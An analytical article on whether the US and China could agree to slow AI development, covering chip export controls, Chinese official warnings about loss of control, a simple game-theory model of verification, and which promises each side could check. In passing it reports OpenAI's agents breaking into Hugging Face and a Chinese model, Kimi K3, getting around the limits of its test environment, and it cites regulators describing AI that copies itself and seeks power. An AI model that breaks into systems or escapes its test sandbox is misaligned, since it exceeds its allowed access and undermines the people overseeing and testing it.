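Global Times also argued that cutting China off would make a loss of control more likely. One incident offers some evidence for this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company investigated with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because American models with tighter restrictions were less useful for the job, according to NDTV's *Explained*.

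### Chip controls as evidence of motive

Amodei had asked for chip controls long before he asked for a slowdown. In January 2025 he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made the controls even more important. That December Tarun Chhabra, who leads Anthropic's work on national security policy, told a Senate committee that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States (Chhabra 2025).

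In September 2026 Amodei argued that export controls should accompany a slowdown because a larger lead over China would give democracies "breathing room" to go slowly, and because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. In November he still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

So Chinese officials are right that he wants to hold back Chinese AI, and he says so openly. But that doesn't show his fear of AI is a pretext. Someone who feared both a runaway system and a Chinese lead would ask for this combination, and so would someone who cared only about Anthropic's sales. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused on these grounds to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese ones, wherever they are. This costs it revenue, but also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to train on Claude's answers.

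Pausing while restricting a rival's chips may still defeat its own purpose. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the version closest to Amodei's assumptions, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but cutting its chip supply does not have that effect.

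If this is right, Beijing is the audience Amodei most needs to convince that the danger is real, and he is much less convincing there because he asks for chip controls in the same essay. He could answer that chip controls work whatever Beijing believes. A model like this only shows what follows from its assumptions, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a slowdown.

### Chinese warnings about loss of control

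Chinese regulators were writing about AI escaping human control two years before Amodei's essay. In a safety framework published in September 2024, they said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, the new principle of "preventing loss of control" was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

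The third version came out in the same month as Amodei's essay and warned that AI had shown a self-accelerating trend that could take it beyond human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). Chinese leader Xi Jinping had said in July that AI should "always remain under human control".

The strongest statement was an essay published in mid-November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and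 that it doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also interpret "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

The evidence is mixed on whether any of this shows real concern. *Qiushi*'s main readers are party officials, and an essay in Chinese on the theory of governance would be an indirect way to impress foreigners. But foreign analysts read the journal closely, as its editors surely know, and the essay came out a few days before Xi met Trump.

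China's AI safety network is better evidence of positioning. China describes it as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that its main job was to represent China abroad, and that it didn't seem set up to test frontier models at home. Since then the government has begun to write more specific rules for AI agents, which looks more like concern than positioning.

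Chinese officials also tend to describe foreign AI as the danger. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Claude Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. His warning serves his government's interests much as Amodei's warning about China serves Anthropic's, and both warnings could be accurate.

Concern doesn't necessarily lead to restraint either. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" to experience them. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Making Zhipu delay that model would be far better evidence of Beijing's fear than another essay, because China would be giving something up.

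### How much trust an agreement needs

If the United States and China can each see what the other does, neither has to decide whether the other is sincere.

Suppose the United States values a slowdown that both countries honour at 10, and a continued race at 4. If it slows down while China secretly races on, it gets *L*. But if it catches China cheating in time, it goes back to racing and gets 4. Write *d* for the chance of catching a cheat in time and *p* for the chance that China keeps its word. Signing is better than racing when

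10*p* + (1 − *p*)[4*d* + *L*(1 − *d*)] > 4.

The table shows how likely China must be to keep its word before the United States should sign.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | If falling behind is worth 0 | If falling behind is worth −20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 80% | 12% | 44% |
| 95% | 3% | 17% |

With good enough checks, even a very suspicious government should sign an agreement to slow AI development. The chance of being caught would also discourage both the United States and China from cheating. Trump's talk is closer to the view that whoever wins AI wins everything. If so, falling behind is a disaster, and an agreement needs either a lot of trust or excellent inspection. A Chinese official could reason the same way about the United States.

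If one country leads the other by six or seven months, an inspector who takes eight months to discover a secret programme is too late.

### What each side could check today

The New Indian Express reports that Amodei proposed four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and he compared it to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

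Earlier negotiators dealt with a similar problem by banning only what other countries could detect. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. An AI treaty limited in the same way would include only some of the restrictions a slowdown needs.

| Promise | Could the other country check it today? |
|---|---|
| Delay the public release of new models | Yes |
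| Make released models behave safely | Partly, and more easily for open-weight models |
| Build no more giant data centres | Mostly, from satellite images and power supplies |
| Train no model above a set size | Not reliably |
| Limit the use of AI to improve AI | No |

Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which got around the limits of its test environment. Anyone can run such tests on an open-weight model like Kimi K3. Chinese testers have a harder time with the best American models, because these are closed and Anthropic won't sell its models to Chinese companies at all. Beijing therefore has to take more on trust about American models than Washington does about Chinese ones.

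Delays to public release are easy to check but do the least to slow AI down, because a company can keep using an unreleased model to build the next one. The last promise in the table covers what worries Amodei most, and only someone inside the company could check it. He thinks embedded evaluators are the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. But Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators Anthropic chose, and Chinese inspectors with an employee's access to Anthropic could learn much more about the company than whether it was keeping its promises.

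Engineers may find ways around this. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six approaches to verification, including security features inside chips, separate devices that monitor them, and programmes for whistleblowers. They thought these could eventually let countries check each other's large-scale AI work without giving away secrets, but many of the technologies had not yet been built or had not been tested against a determined cheat. A year later, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues were still urging the American government to speed up development of these technologies. They also wanted it to extend its lead over China, partly for leverage in negotiations.

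Most of these methods depend on knowing where the chips are. Export controls may make that harder in the long run by giving China another reason to make its own chips, which outsiders would struggle to count.

The two governments have so far agreed on things that need little checking. After Xi's visit in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting added little detail.

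Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the American government on AI through their company Gladstone AI, don't expect a treaty, partly because the Senate would have to ratify it. In Shapira, *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predict the two presidents will make a deal directly after an AI disaster that kills a great many people. Trump would then want to be certain that China had stopped, but Jeremie Harris said the technology to confirm this with confidence does not exist today.
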